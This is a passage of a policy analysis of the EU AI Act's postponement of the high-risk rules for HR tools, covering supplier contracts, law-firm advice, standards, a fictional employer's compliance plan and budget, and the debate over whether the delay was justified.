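Article 25(4) governs contracts between a provider and its own suppliers, so it does not help an ordinary deployer. An employer that buys a finished HR tool has to negotiate for the terms it needs. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026), a law firm's note for employers, recommends asking HR suppliers for their compliance plans and checking how the contract divides the risk. Fisher Phillips' *EU Overhauls AI Act Just Before Key Deadline* advises confirming that suppliers will meet their own obligations in time.

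The duties that the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page lists for deployers show which terms matter most.

| Term | What the supplier should promise | What the employer needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | A list of intended and excluded uses | Classifying the tool and not becoming its provider by accident |
| Instructions | Complete instructions, updated with each version | Using and monitoring the tool as Article 26 requires |
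| Logs | Access during the contract and an export when it ends | Keeping records and reconstructing a disputed decision |
| Notice of design changes | Advance notice, with a reasoned view on whether the change is significant | Knowing when the exemption ends and preparing for it |
| Bias results | Results for each group tested, with sample sizes, repeated after major updates | Spotting discrimination and defending justified criteria |
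| Help with explanations | The main factors behind an individual score, within ten working days | Answering applicants within the GDPR's one-month limit and, later, under Article 86 |
| Sales and version history | The date of the first EU sale and a dated list of changes | Proving that the tool is exempt |

The notice term needs the most careful drafting. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists model updates and change management among the points contracts will have to settle. Requiring notice of "material changes" is too vague, because a supplier may regard a new language model as routine. Kestrel could ask for a clause that reads, "The supplier will give 60 days' written notice before it replaces or retrains the model, adds a data source or changes how scores are calculated." It should also ask for the right to stay on the old version during those 60 days and to end the contract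 without penalty if it does not want the new one.

Suppliers may refuse to share bias test results, citing confidentiality. A summary is often enough if it shows which groups the supplier tested, how many applications it used, and how far the groups' pass rates differed. An employer cannot check a bare claim that the tool is "bias-free". DLA Piper also mentions audit rights, which a large customer might obtain. A shop with eight employees will usually have to accept standard terms, so it should compare what suppliers publish before choosing one.

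An employer cannot transfer its own duties by contract. If Kestrel fails to inform its workers because the supplier did not tell it about a change, the authority can still act against Kestrel, which would then have to recover its loss from the supplier. The contract should therefore state that the supplier pays for losses caused by missing or false information, and any cap on the supplier's liability should be high enough to cover a meaningful share of those losses.

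## How to use the time until December 2027

The postponement gave employers sixteen more months, four of which had passed by 5 December 2026. The remaining year is enough to prepare a few HR tools, but an employer that waits for every standard and guideline could run out of time for slower tasks, such as renegotiating contracts and consulting workers.

### What six law firms advised

Between May and July 2026, six law firms and networks published advice on the postponement. They agreed that it was not a repeal but differed on how urgently employers should act.

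Ogletree Deakins, a US employment law firm, was the most cautious. In June, before the Council had approved the delay, it suggested that employers might keep preparing for August 2026 in case approval fell through. That was sensible then, but the August deadline no longer applies to high-risk tools. Morgan Lewis called the delay "additional preparation time, not a reprieve" and gave the fullest list of steps for HR. Lewis Silkin warned in July that classification, supplier talks and documentation would still take substantial work, and advised companies not to slow down.

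The mildest advice came from *EU moves to slim down and delay parts of its AI Act* (2026), published by Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms. It called the breathing space "real and welcome" because companies could build programmes that work instead of rushing to meet a deadline. Three people at Lewis Silkin wrote it, so the two publications are not independent opinions.

Cuatrecasas focused on duties that already apply and argued that employers who deal with those first will be better prepared in December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explained eight changes to the law but did not give HR departments practical steps.

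The usual advice to list tools, name owners, check suppliers and train staff therefore comes from only some of the six. Some of these steps are already legal duties.

| Step | Who recommends it | Does the law require it now? |
|---|---|---|
| List all AI tools | Morgan Lewis, Lewis Silkin, Ogletree Deakins | Not under the AI Act, though the GDPR's processing records cover part of it |
| Name people responsible for AI | Morgan Lewis, Lewis Silkin | No |
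| Check suppliers' plans and contracts | Morgan Lewis, Lewis Silkin | Only for data protection |
| Support staff's AI literacy | Morgan Lewis, Lewis Silkin, Cuatrecasas | Yes |
| Review fully automated decisions | Morgan Lewis, Cuatrecasas | Yes, under the GDPR |
| Inform or consult workers' representatives | Morgan Lewis, Cuatrecasas | Often, under national law |
| Set up incident reporting and inform the board of major AI risks | Lewis Silkin | Not under the AI Act for HR tools |

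These firms all sell compliance advice, so they benefit when employers start early. Their advice may still be right, but none estimates how many hours the work takes or what an employer would lose by starting six months later.

Advice from before July can also be out of date. In May, Ius Laboris put the limit for small mid-caps at 500 employees, but Orrick notes that the enacted limit is 750. Kestrel Logistics, with 600 employees, would have wrongly concluded from the earlier figure that it did not qualify for the lower maximum fines.

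### Where the European standards stand

The standards bodies have finished EN 18286, one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep its products compliant. The standard is for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026).

The other standards are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that in October 2025 the standards bodies took exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. One measure was to ask for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. So in June 2026 Morgan Lewis told employers to expect many of the standards by late 2026. On 21 October, however, the European Parliamentary Research Service reported that all but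 EN 18286 were still in development.

A finished standard also needs the Commission's approval. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks that the standard accurately reflects the Act before submitting it for listing in the Official Journal. The listing gives suppliers the presumption of compliance. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its listing to 14 October, 94 days later. If the other standards take as long, the standards bodies must adopt them by 30 August 2027 for suppliers to rely on them from 2 December. One case is a weak basis for a forecast, but a standard adopted in the autumn of 2027 would probably come too late.

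Employers that only use bought tools do not need to wait for the missing standards, which mainly help providers show that they comply. An employer can ask whether its supplier follows EN 18286, but even a supplier with excellent procedures can sell a CV ranker that treats women unfairly. The missing standards matter more to an employer that builds its own tools and so has a provider's duties.

### When guidance for deployers is due

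The Commission still has no deadline for its guidelines on Article 26. It originally planned to issue guidelines on provider and deployer obligations during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. By May it was promising them only for "the future", in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). No draft appears to have been published by 5 December 2026.

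The European Union set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on AI in regulated products such as lifts. Recruiters have no such date for guidance on HR tools, although the rules for those tools start eight months earlier than the rules for regulated products. The Commission's record gives little reason to expect prompt guidance, since even the draft of its classification guidelines came more than three months late.

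The Commission must involve the AI Board when it issues guidelines. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Board's next meeting is expected in early March 2027, so employers could check for news then.

On 16 November the European Commission published a draft template for public employers and others who must assess a tool's impact on fundamental rights, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers need an assessment and when they must do it. That could help organisations such as private hospitals, whose position is less clear than a city council's. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers covered by Article 27 will have to use the final template, so a city council that designs its own form now may have to transfer its answers later.

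### Starting now or waiting

Employers have reasonable grounds to wait. The final classification guidelines could change the status of a borderline tool, and guidelines on Article 26 could make an employer's new oversight procedure look inadequate or excessive. Many tools already in use may also stay exempt after December 2027. An employer that writes full procedures for a tool and replaces it nine months later has wasted much of that work.

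The reason to start early is that some tasks cannot be sped up by working harder. Contracts are the clearest example. If Kestrel's performance-scoring tool is on a yearly contract that renews on 1 January 2028 unless Kestrel gives six months' notice, Kestrel must decide by 30 June 2027. If it waits until September to review the contract, it could be tied to an unsuitable supplier until the end of 2028.

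The timing of consultation also depends on other people's schedules, particularly in Germany, where works councils can delay many of these tools, and in France, where even a pilot may have to wait for consultation.

Bias testing can take longest, because an employer needs enough applicants to tell a real difference from chance. In the earlier example, Kestrel's ranker passed 25% of the men and 15% of the women, a gap that could easily be due to chance in a single vacancy. If the same rates hold over three such vacancies, the probability of chance alone producing a gap that large falls below one in a hundred. But if the ranker passes 20% of the women, Kestrel needs about twelve vacancies to be equally sure, which takes a year at one vacancy a month.

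Kestrel could save time by using past results it still lawfully holds, or by testing the ranker with pairs of invented CVs. The paired test takes a day or two, but it may miss a problem that arises only with real careers, such as a penalty for parental leave.

Employers should immediately correct anything that breaks current law, then start on contracts, consultation and data collection, which will be useful whatever guidelines the Commission publishes. They can leave the detailed Article 26 procedures until the summer of 2027, but no later, because the duties will start on 2 December even if the guidelines never appear.

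### A plan for one employer with five tools

Most of the work at Kestrel concerns its three high-risk tools: the CV ranker, the shift planner and the performance-scoring tool. The interview scheduler and the HR policy chatbot need much less. The hours and costs below are illustrative and assume staff time costs €40 an hour.

| When | Step | Owner | Hours | Cost | Required now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
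| December 2026 | Stop the ranker's automatic rejections, check all five tools for banned functions and add any missing AI notices | Head of recruitment | 30 | €1,200 | Yes |
| December 2026 to January 2027 | Complete data protection impact assessments for the ranker, planner and scoring tool | HR director | 120 | €4,800 | Yes |
| January | List every AI tool and feature used in HR work | HR systems manager | 80 | €3,200 | No |
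| January to February | Train 56 recruiters, managers and HR staff | Training manager | 250 | €10,000 | Yes |
| January to November | Test the ranker, planner and scoring tool for bias | HR analyst | 150 | €6,000 | No |
| February to April | Obtain suppliers' documents and negotiate better contract terms | Buyer | 100 | €4,000 | No |
| April to June | Discuss the tools with workers' representatives in Belgium and Poland | HR director | 90 | €3,600 | Depends on national law |
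| June | Recheck the classifications and decide which tools to keep, change or replace | Operations director | 40 | €1,600 | No |
| July to September | Write rules for oversight, monitoring, logs, incidents and notices | Head of legal | 150 | €6,000 | No |
| October | Rehearse the new rules | Internal auditor | 60 | €2,400 | No |
| November | Record each tool's version and settings, and send the final notices | HR systems manager | 30 | €1,200 | No |
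| **Total** | | | **1,100** | **€44,000** | |

The CV ranker comes first because Kestrel is probably already breaking the GDPR by letting it reject applicants. In the earlier example, nobody read 141 of the applications. If a recruiter spends three minutes on each, that adds about seven hours and some €280 per vacancy. The table leaves out this extra work. Kestrel should also have completed the impact assessments before it began using the tools, so any that are missing cannot wait for the full inventory.

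Most of the discussions with workers' representatives are about the shift planner and the scoring tool, because these affect people who already work at Kestrel. The table allows three months for the discussions, but Kestrel must immediately hold any consultation that national law already requires. Warehouse staff may know things that the supplier does not, for example that the planner counts a late bus as poor punctuality.

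The interview scheduler and the chatbot need only a few hours of work each. Kestrel should get the scheduler's supplier to explain in writing which exception it relies on, and check that the chatbot tells users it is AI. It should look at both again if the supplier adds a function.

By the end of June, Kestrel will have the suppliers' answers, the workers' comments and about six months of test results. It can then decide whether to give notice on the scoring tool and whether to switch to a shift planner that does not use individual performance data. If the ranker's supplier won't promise to announce changes to its model, Kestrel should assume that the exemption for existing systems could end without warning, and prepare for the full duties.

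In the October rehearsal, the auditor could ask for the full record of a decision made in May. She could also tell the recruiters one morning that the ranker is suspended, to see whether they can continue without it and know whom to inform. The employer would then have the remaining weeks to fix any problems.

Even if Kestrel did nothing about the high-risk rules, it would still have to spend 400 of the 1,100 hours, or €16,000, on duties that already apply. New guidelines would mainly affect the June classification check and the written rules, which together take 190 hours and cost €7,600. Postponing the whole plan until the guidelines arrive would therefore protect about 17% of the budget but put the contract deadline and the test data at risk.

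### What compliance costs

People estimating AI Act budgets often confuse providers' costs with deployers' costs. In *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, Mills (2026) cites an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system, which he attributes to the Commission. Mills says the figure applies to systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules. HR software usually isn't, and quality management is a provider's duty. The article gives no figure for deployers, so an employer can't reliably estimate its costs by multiplying this figure by the number of tools it uses.

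The Commission estimated costs separately for suppliers and users, now called deployers, in the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the Act. It expected suppliers to spend about €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. For users, it estimated €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the time spent on human oversight.

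The estimate for users is the relevant one for most employers, but it leaves out duties that lawmakers added later, including the fundamental rights impact assessment. It also depends heavily on how the employer uses the tool. A recruiter who reviews 20 rankings a year needs far less time for oversight than a team that handles 20,000 applications.

Kestrel's €44,000 covers one year of preparation and leaves out several expenses. Ten hours with an outside lawyer at €300 an hour would add €3,000. Suppliers may charge for log exports or bias results, and staff will spend time on oversight every year after the rules start.

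### How ready employers are

Research on AI suppliers or on the spread of AI is weak evidence of whether employers are ready. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the French company Mistral and the German defence company Helsing, to examine how companies, especially start-ups and smaller firms, were dealing with the planned standards. The sample was small and included only developers, and the paper was published in March 2025, before the Commission proposed the delay.

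The October 2026 survey that Aloisi and De Stefano cite is more relevant to workplaces. But the figure they take from it measures use, which doesn't show whether a company knows who is responsible for a tool, even one it has used for years.

Employers should consider who sponsored any survey of readiness, because a company that sells compliance software gains from alarming results. The wording of the questions also matters, since a manager may truthfully answer that her company is "preparing for the AI Act" when it has only signed up for a webinar. Asking whether the company has a list of its AI tools, and when someone last updated it, would be more useful.

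### Signs that preparation is failing

**The inventory lists products but not features.** An employer may have bought its HR software as a simple database and never recorded it as AI. If the supplier later adds a "best match" score and switches it on by default, recruiters may start using a high-risk function that nobody approved, and an inventory based on purchase records will miss it. The HR systems manager should export the list of active features after each major update and ask a few recruiters to show how they fill a vacancy.

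**The supplier offers a label instead of evidence.** The set of harmonised standards is still incomplete. If a supplier describes its candidate-ranking tool as "fully AI Act certified", the employer should ask who certified it, against which requirements and for which version. A careful supplier will explain what it has finished and what it is still working on.

Each high-risk tool needs a named person with the authority to switch it off, and a deputy to cover holidays. A steering committee that meets every three months cannot suspend a faulty candidate-ranking tool quickly enough.

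If Kestrel completes three impact assessments without changing a single setting, notice or working rule, either its tools were already in excellent order or its staff treated the assessments as a formality. The second explanation is more likely if the three documents contain the same paragraphs.

**The employer keeps no results to test.** An HR analyst who starts the bias test in October may find that the system deleted rejected applicants' scores after a month. Kestrel should work out in January which results it may lawfully keep, for how long and in what form.

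A policy that still gives August 2026 as the start date for high-risk tools, or promises every employee a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, probably describes the law as it stood before the July amendment. Employers should check it against the current text before managers rely on it.

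## Whether the delay was justified

The European Union had good reasons to give suppliers of HR tools more time, but weaker reasons to postpone employers' duty to tell workers and applicants about those tools, because employers can write a notice without a technical standard. Most participants in the debate argued about the delay as a whole.

### The case for more time

On 3 July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the Act, including the high-risk rules, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The Commission declined, but proposed a delay less than five months later.

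In recital 2 of the amending regulation, the European Union blamed late standards and late national authorities for a compliance burden "heavier than expected".

DIGITALEUROPE, the digital industry's trade association, set out the practical case for the delay in *AI omnibus* (2026). It acknowledged that standards are voluntary but said most companies prefer to follow them, especially small ones with few legal staff. It expected several standards only in late 2026 or 2027, and said companies usually need at least twelve months after a standard is officially listed to build it into their products. Member states were also late in naming their authorities, and only 8 of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*.

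Business groups also pointed to cost. ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* cites a Commission analysis in which a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system could pay up to €319,000 at first and €150,000 a year afterwards. These costs fall on suppliers, so an employer that buys a CV ranker would pay them only through its price.

Other business groups gave shorter endorsements. In *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), the employers' federation BusinessEurope welcomed the flexible timing and called the package a response to business owners' long-standing demands, "not about yielding to external pressure". EuroCommerce, which represents retailers and wholesalers, called the new timeline "more realistic", according to EUbusiness.

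The HR software industry mostly agreed. *The EU AI Act Gets a Practical Update*, by the job-board software company Jobiqo, presents the delay as realistic preparation time that leaves the core obligations in place. Workday, a large HR software supplier, supported timelines that follow the technical standards, but it tells customers that it already works to an "EU AI Act-ready standard". If so, Workday hardly needed sixteen more months, although smaller suppliers may be much further behind.

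WEC-Europe (2026), the recruitment agencies' federation, urged the EU to enforce its existing rules, including those on AI, instead of passing new labour laws. Its key messages do not mention the postponement.

### The case against

Forty-three associations asked the Commission on 9 July 2025 not to delay or reopen the Act, as reported in Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*.

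The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called the whole digital package the largest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Its *Commission must respect EU rule-making rather than bowing to Silicon Valley* (2025) objected to delaying and weakening the rules for high-risk AI at work and asked the Commission to withdraw the proposals. ETUC's deputy general secretary, Isabelle Schömann, argued that none of the proposals would make Europe more competitive and that protecting workers' data "is not a regulatory burden".

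industriAll Europe is a less direct witness against the delay for hiring tools. industriAll Europe's *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), a letter sent the day before the May deal, attacked plans to take machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. After the deal, industriAll Europe spoke of a "dangerous turning point" for workers who operate machines. Neither text objects to the later date for recruitment software.

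In the broadest case against the delay, nine civil-society organisations argue in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* that delaying safeguards also delays accountability, because suppliers can sell potentially harmful systems for longer without risk management, documentation or human oversight. In Amnesty International's *EU*, published before the final votes, the same organisations urged Parliament and the Council to reject the deal.

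They also criticised the process. The European Commission prepared no separate impact assessment, saying its amendments were technical. It estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but the estimate leaves out anything that applicants and workers might lose. DIGITALEUROPE also disliked the haste, but because it wanted lawmakers to pass the delay on its own and then take their time over deeper cuts to the Act.

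The data protection authorities took a position between the two camps. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) of 20 January, they accepted that some reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective" and partly outside the Commission's control. They still worried about fundamental rights while AI was changing so fast, and doubted that a movable start date would give companies legal certainty. In a press release the next day, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked lawmakers to keep any delay as short as possible.

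Lawmakers met the objection about certainty by fixing the dates. The two bodies had also suggested considering whether to keep the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency, but lawmakers did not take this up.

### Whether employers' duties needed technical standards

The two data protection bodies based that suggestion on the differences between suppliers' and employers' duties. A supplier must show that its ranker is accurate and that its training data are good enough. Without a standard, the supplier has to decide how much testing will satisfy an authority. Employers' duties under Article 26 vary more.

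| Employer's duty | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Telling workers and their representatives | Knowing that the tool is high-risk |
| Telling applicants | Knowing that the tool is high-risk |
| Appointing competent overseers | Partly on the supplier, which must build in ways to question and override results |
| Following the instructions | The supplier, which must write adequate instructions first |
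| Keeping logs | The supplier, whose system must produce them |
| Suspending the tool and reporting risks | Partly on an authority that can receive the report |

The delay makes sense for most of the duties in the lower rows of the table, because an employer can hardly follow instructions that its supplier has not yet had to write. That reason does not apply to the two notices. Cuatrecasas confirms that the postponement also covers the information employers owe to staff and their representatives.

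A very similar duty, to tell people when they are talking to an AI chatbot, has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU plans no harmonised standards for it. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for a twelve-month grace period because official guidance was late, but lawmakers did not grant it for this duty. A company that can tell an applicant she is talking to a machine can also tell her that a machine has scored her.

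Defenders of the delay could argue that employers must first know whether their tools are high-risk, and that the Commission published its draft guidelines on this less than eleven weeks before the old deadline. This argument is fair for borderline tools, such as a search function that sorts candidates by relevance, but much weaker for a CV ranker. An employer would also have harmed nobody by giving notice of a tool that later turned out not to be high-risk.

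The German employers' confederation, BDA, wanted lawmakers to delete the duty to inform workers altogether, because an EU directive from 2002 already requires employers to inform and consult staff. But under that directive employers inform and consult workers' representatives, whereas Article 26(7) entitles each affected worker to the information. Job applicants have no such representatives, so the directive doesn't help them.

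Postponing these two notices is the hardest part of the delay to defend, because lawmakers could have kept the August 2026 date for them with little downside.

### Whether existing law protects people meanwhile

In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the European Parliament’s INL on AI at work* (2025), employers' and business representatives opposed a new law on AI at work, arguing that the AI Act, the GDPR and labour law already gave the EU a comprehensive framework for AI in employment.

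Two months later, DIGITALEUROPE asked lawmakers to postpone a central part of the framework it had relied on. It could reply that a postponed rule is still law and that companies are preparing for it. That answers the claim that Europe needs another law, but the postponed rule does not protect people who apply for jobs before it takes effect.

Existing law protects people best when decisions are fully automated. ActuIA notes that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply directly if a scoring tool advises a committee that has real discretion, even though the tool falls under Annex III of the AI Act.

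Suppose Kestrel's performance-scoring tool rates a worker at 41 out of 100. Her manager reads the rating, listens to her side and refuses her promotion. Kestrel was required to tell her about the profiling and assess its risks beforehand, and it may not discriminate against her. She can also complain about a bad decision. But the tool's supplier does not yet have to meet the Act's accuracy requirements, and the Act does not yet require Kestrel to keep the tool's logs. Both requirements are meant to make bad decisions less likely.

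Unions doubt that the AI Act would have closed the gap in workers' protection even if it had applied on time. In an ETUC statement that industriAll Europe published after Parliament's vote in March, Schömann said the Act "did little" to ensure that the spread of AI at work respects workers' rights. ETUC wants the planned Quality Jobs Act to let workers challenge and overturn automated decisions, and to ban the processing of psychological data and of personal data unrelated to work. On that view, the sixteen-month delay matters less than the lack of such a law.

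In a reply to the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), the European Commission (2026) maintained that recruitment AI should count as high-risk because it may materially affect people's rights and opportunities. The EESC, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, had supported later deadlines. EESC's *Digital Omnibus* recommends matching them to the availability of standards, and involving employers and unions in writing those standards where necessary.

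### How many people the delay affects

The delay changes nothing for many people assessed by software during the sixteen months, because the original timetable would also have exempted existing tools. For others, its effect could last much longer because, as the EDPB and EDPS pointed out, moving the cut-off date from August 2026 to December 2027 lets more systems qualify for the exemption. In 2021, both bodies had already opposed exempting existing systems.

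The table assumes a private employer and treats a new language model as a significant change.

| Tool | Original timetable | Current timetable | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sold in June 2025, never changed | Exempt | Exempt | None |
| First sold in June 2025, new language model in March 2027 | Covered from March 2027 | Exempt until a significant change after the new cut-off | Applicants lose protection from March 2027 |
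| First sold in March 2027, never changed | Covered from the first day | Exempt with no end date | Applicants lose protection indefinitely |
| First sold in January 2028 | Covered | Covered | None |

Elena, whom Kestrel's ranker rejected in November 2026, probably lost nothing through the delay. The supplier first sold that ranker in March 2026, so it would have been exempt under the old timetable too. But the delay would still affect someone who applies in 2030 to a company using a ranker first sold in March 2027 and unchanged since.

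Critics who say the delay means sixteen months without safeguards therefore overstate the immediate loss. They also understate the lasting loss, whose size depends on how often suppliers change their products.

The available surveys cannot show how many people this affects. Eurostat's figures for 2025 cover AI used for any purpose. The 42% figure from the October 2026 survey that Aloisi and De Stefano cite is more relevant, but it combines AI with algorithmic management and does not isolate hiring. The two surveys also used different questions and sampled different companies, so comparing them does not measure growth.

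A proper estimate would need the number of applications that high-risk tools score, and the share of those tools that suppliers launched or significantly changed between the two cut-off dates. For every million applications, the delay would remove protection from 50,000 if those new or changed tools handled 5% of them, and from 500,000 if they handled half. The estimate would still count applications rather than people, and one jobseeker may send dozens.

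Evidence of harm is also patchy. The experiments at the University of Washington and the Joint Research Centre show how people respond to a discriminatory tool, but not how many tools on the market discriminate. The Bologna court's ruling on Deliveroo concerned a real system, but one that allocated shifts to riders.

In a US lawsuit, job applicants allege that Workday's widely used screening software disadvantaged people aged 40 and over, which Workday denies. In May 2025 a federal court in California let them pursue the age claim together but did not decide whether the software discriminates.

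None of this shows how common bias is in the tools that European employers buy. Outsiders rarely see the results, so the lack of evidence does not show that the tools are fair. The postponed rules would have required suppliers of covered tools to examine their data for bias and document the results for the authorities, so the delay also postpones some of the evidence that would show how much harm it did.

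### Whether a second delay is now likelier

AlgorithmWatch and its partners fear that the delay has set a precedent. They argue that if lawmakers reopen a law before it applies, powerful companies can treat its implementation as a second chance to weaken rules they dislike. The Commission's own reversal gives this argument some support, since it ruled out a delay in July 2025 and then proposed one that November.

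The late standards could also be a reason to ask for another delay. If companies need twelve months after a standard's listing, as DIGITALEUROPE says, any standard listed after 2 December 2026 comes too late for the new deadline. All but one of the standards were still in development in late October. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA had already asked for the high-risk rules to start a year after the standards were in place, according to Niestadt. The Commission is also reviewing the combined effect of the EU's digital laws, and that review could lead to further amendments.

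But there are good reasons to expect the date to hold. Lawmakers rejected a start date that depended on standards, and in recital 40 they stated their aim "to avoid further delays". DIGITALEUROPE and CCIA Europe, another technology association, had asked for December 2027 as a fixed date, so it would be awkward for them to call it unworkable.

As of 5 December 2026, no EU institution appears to have proposed a second postponement. Uuk reports that the Commission's draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments is still based on the duty starting on 2 December 2027.

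Recent calls for full enforcement have mostly concerned parts of the Act other than its rules on hiring software. In November, after security incidents involving the most advanced AI models, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of Parliament and several researchers, sent EU leaders a letter urging them to enforce the rules for such models. ETUC's leaders have continued to criticise the machinery changes, most recently in Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers*.

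The first delay has probably made a second one more likely, but an employer would be unwise to plan on it. The amending regulation took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, even though lawmakers were hurrying. At the same pace, the Commission would have to propose another delay by 27 March 2027 for it to take effect before the high-risk rules start.
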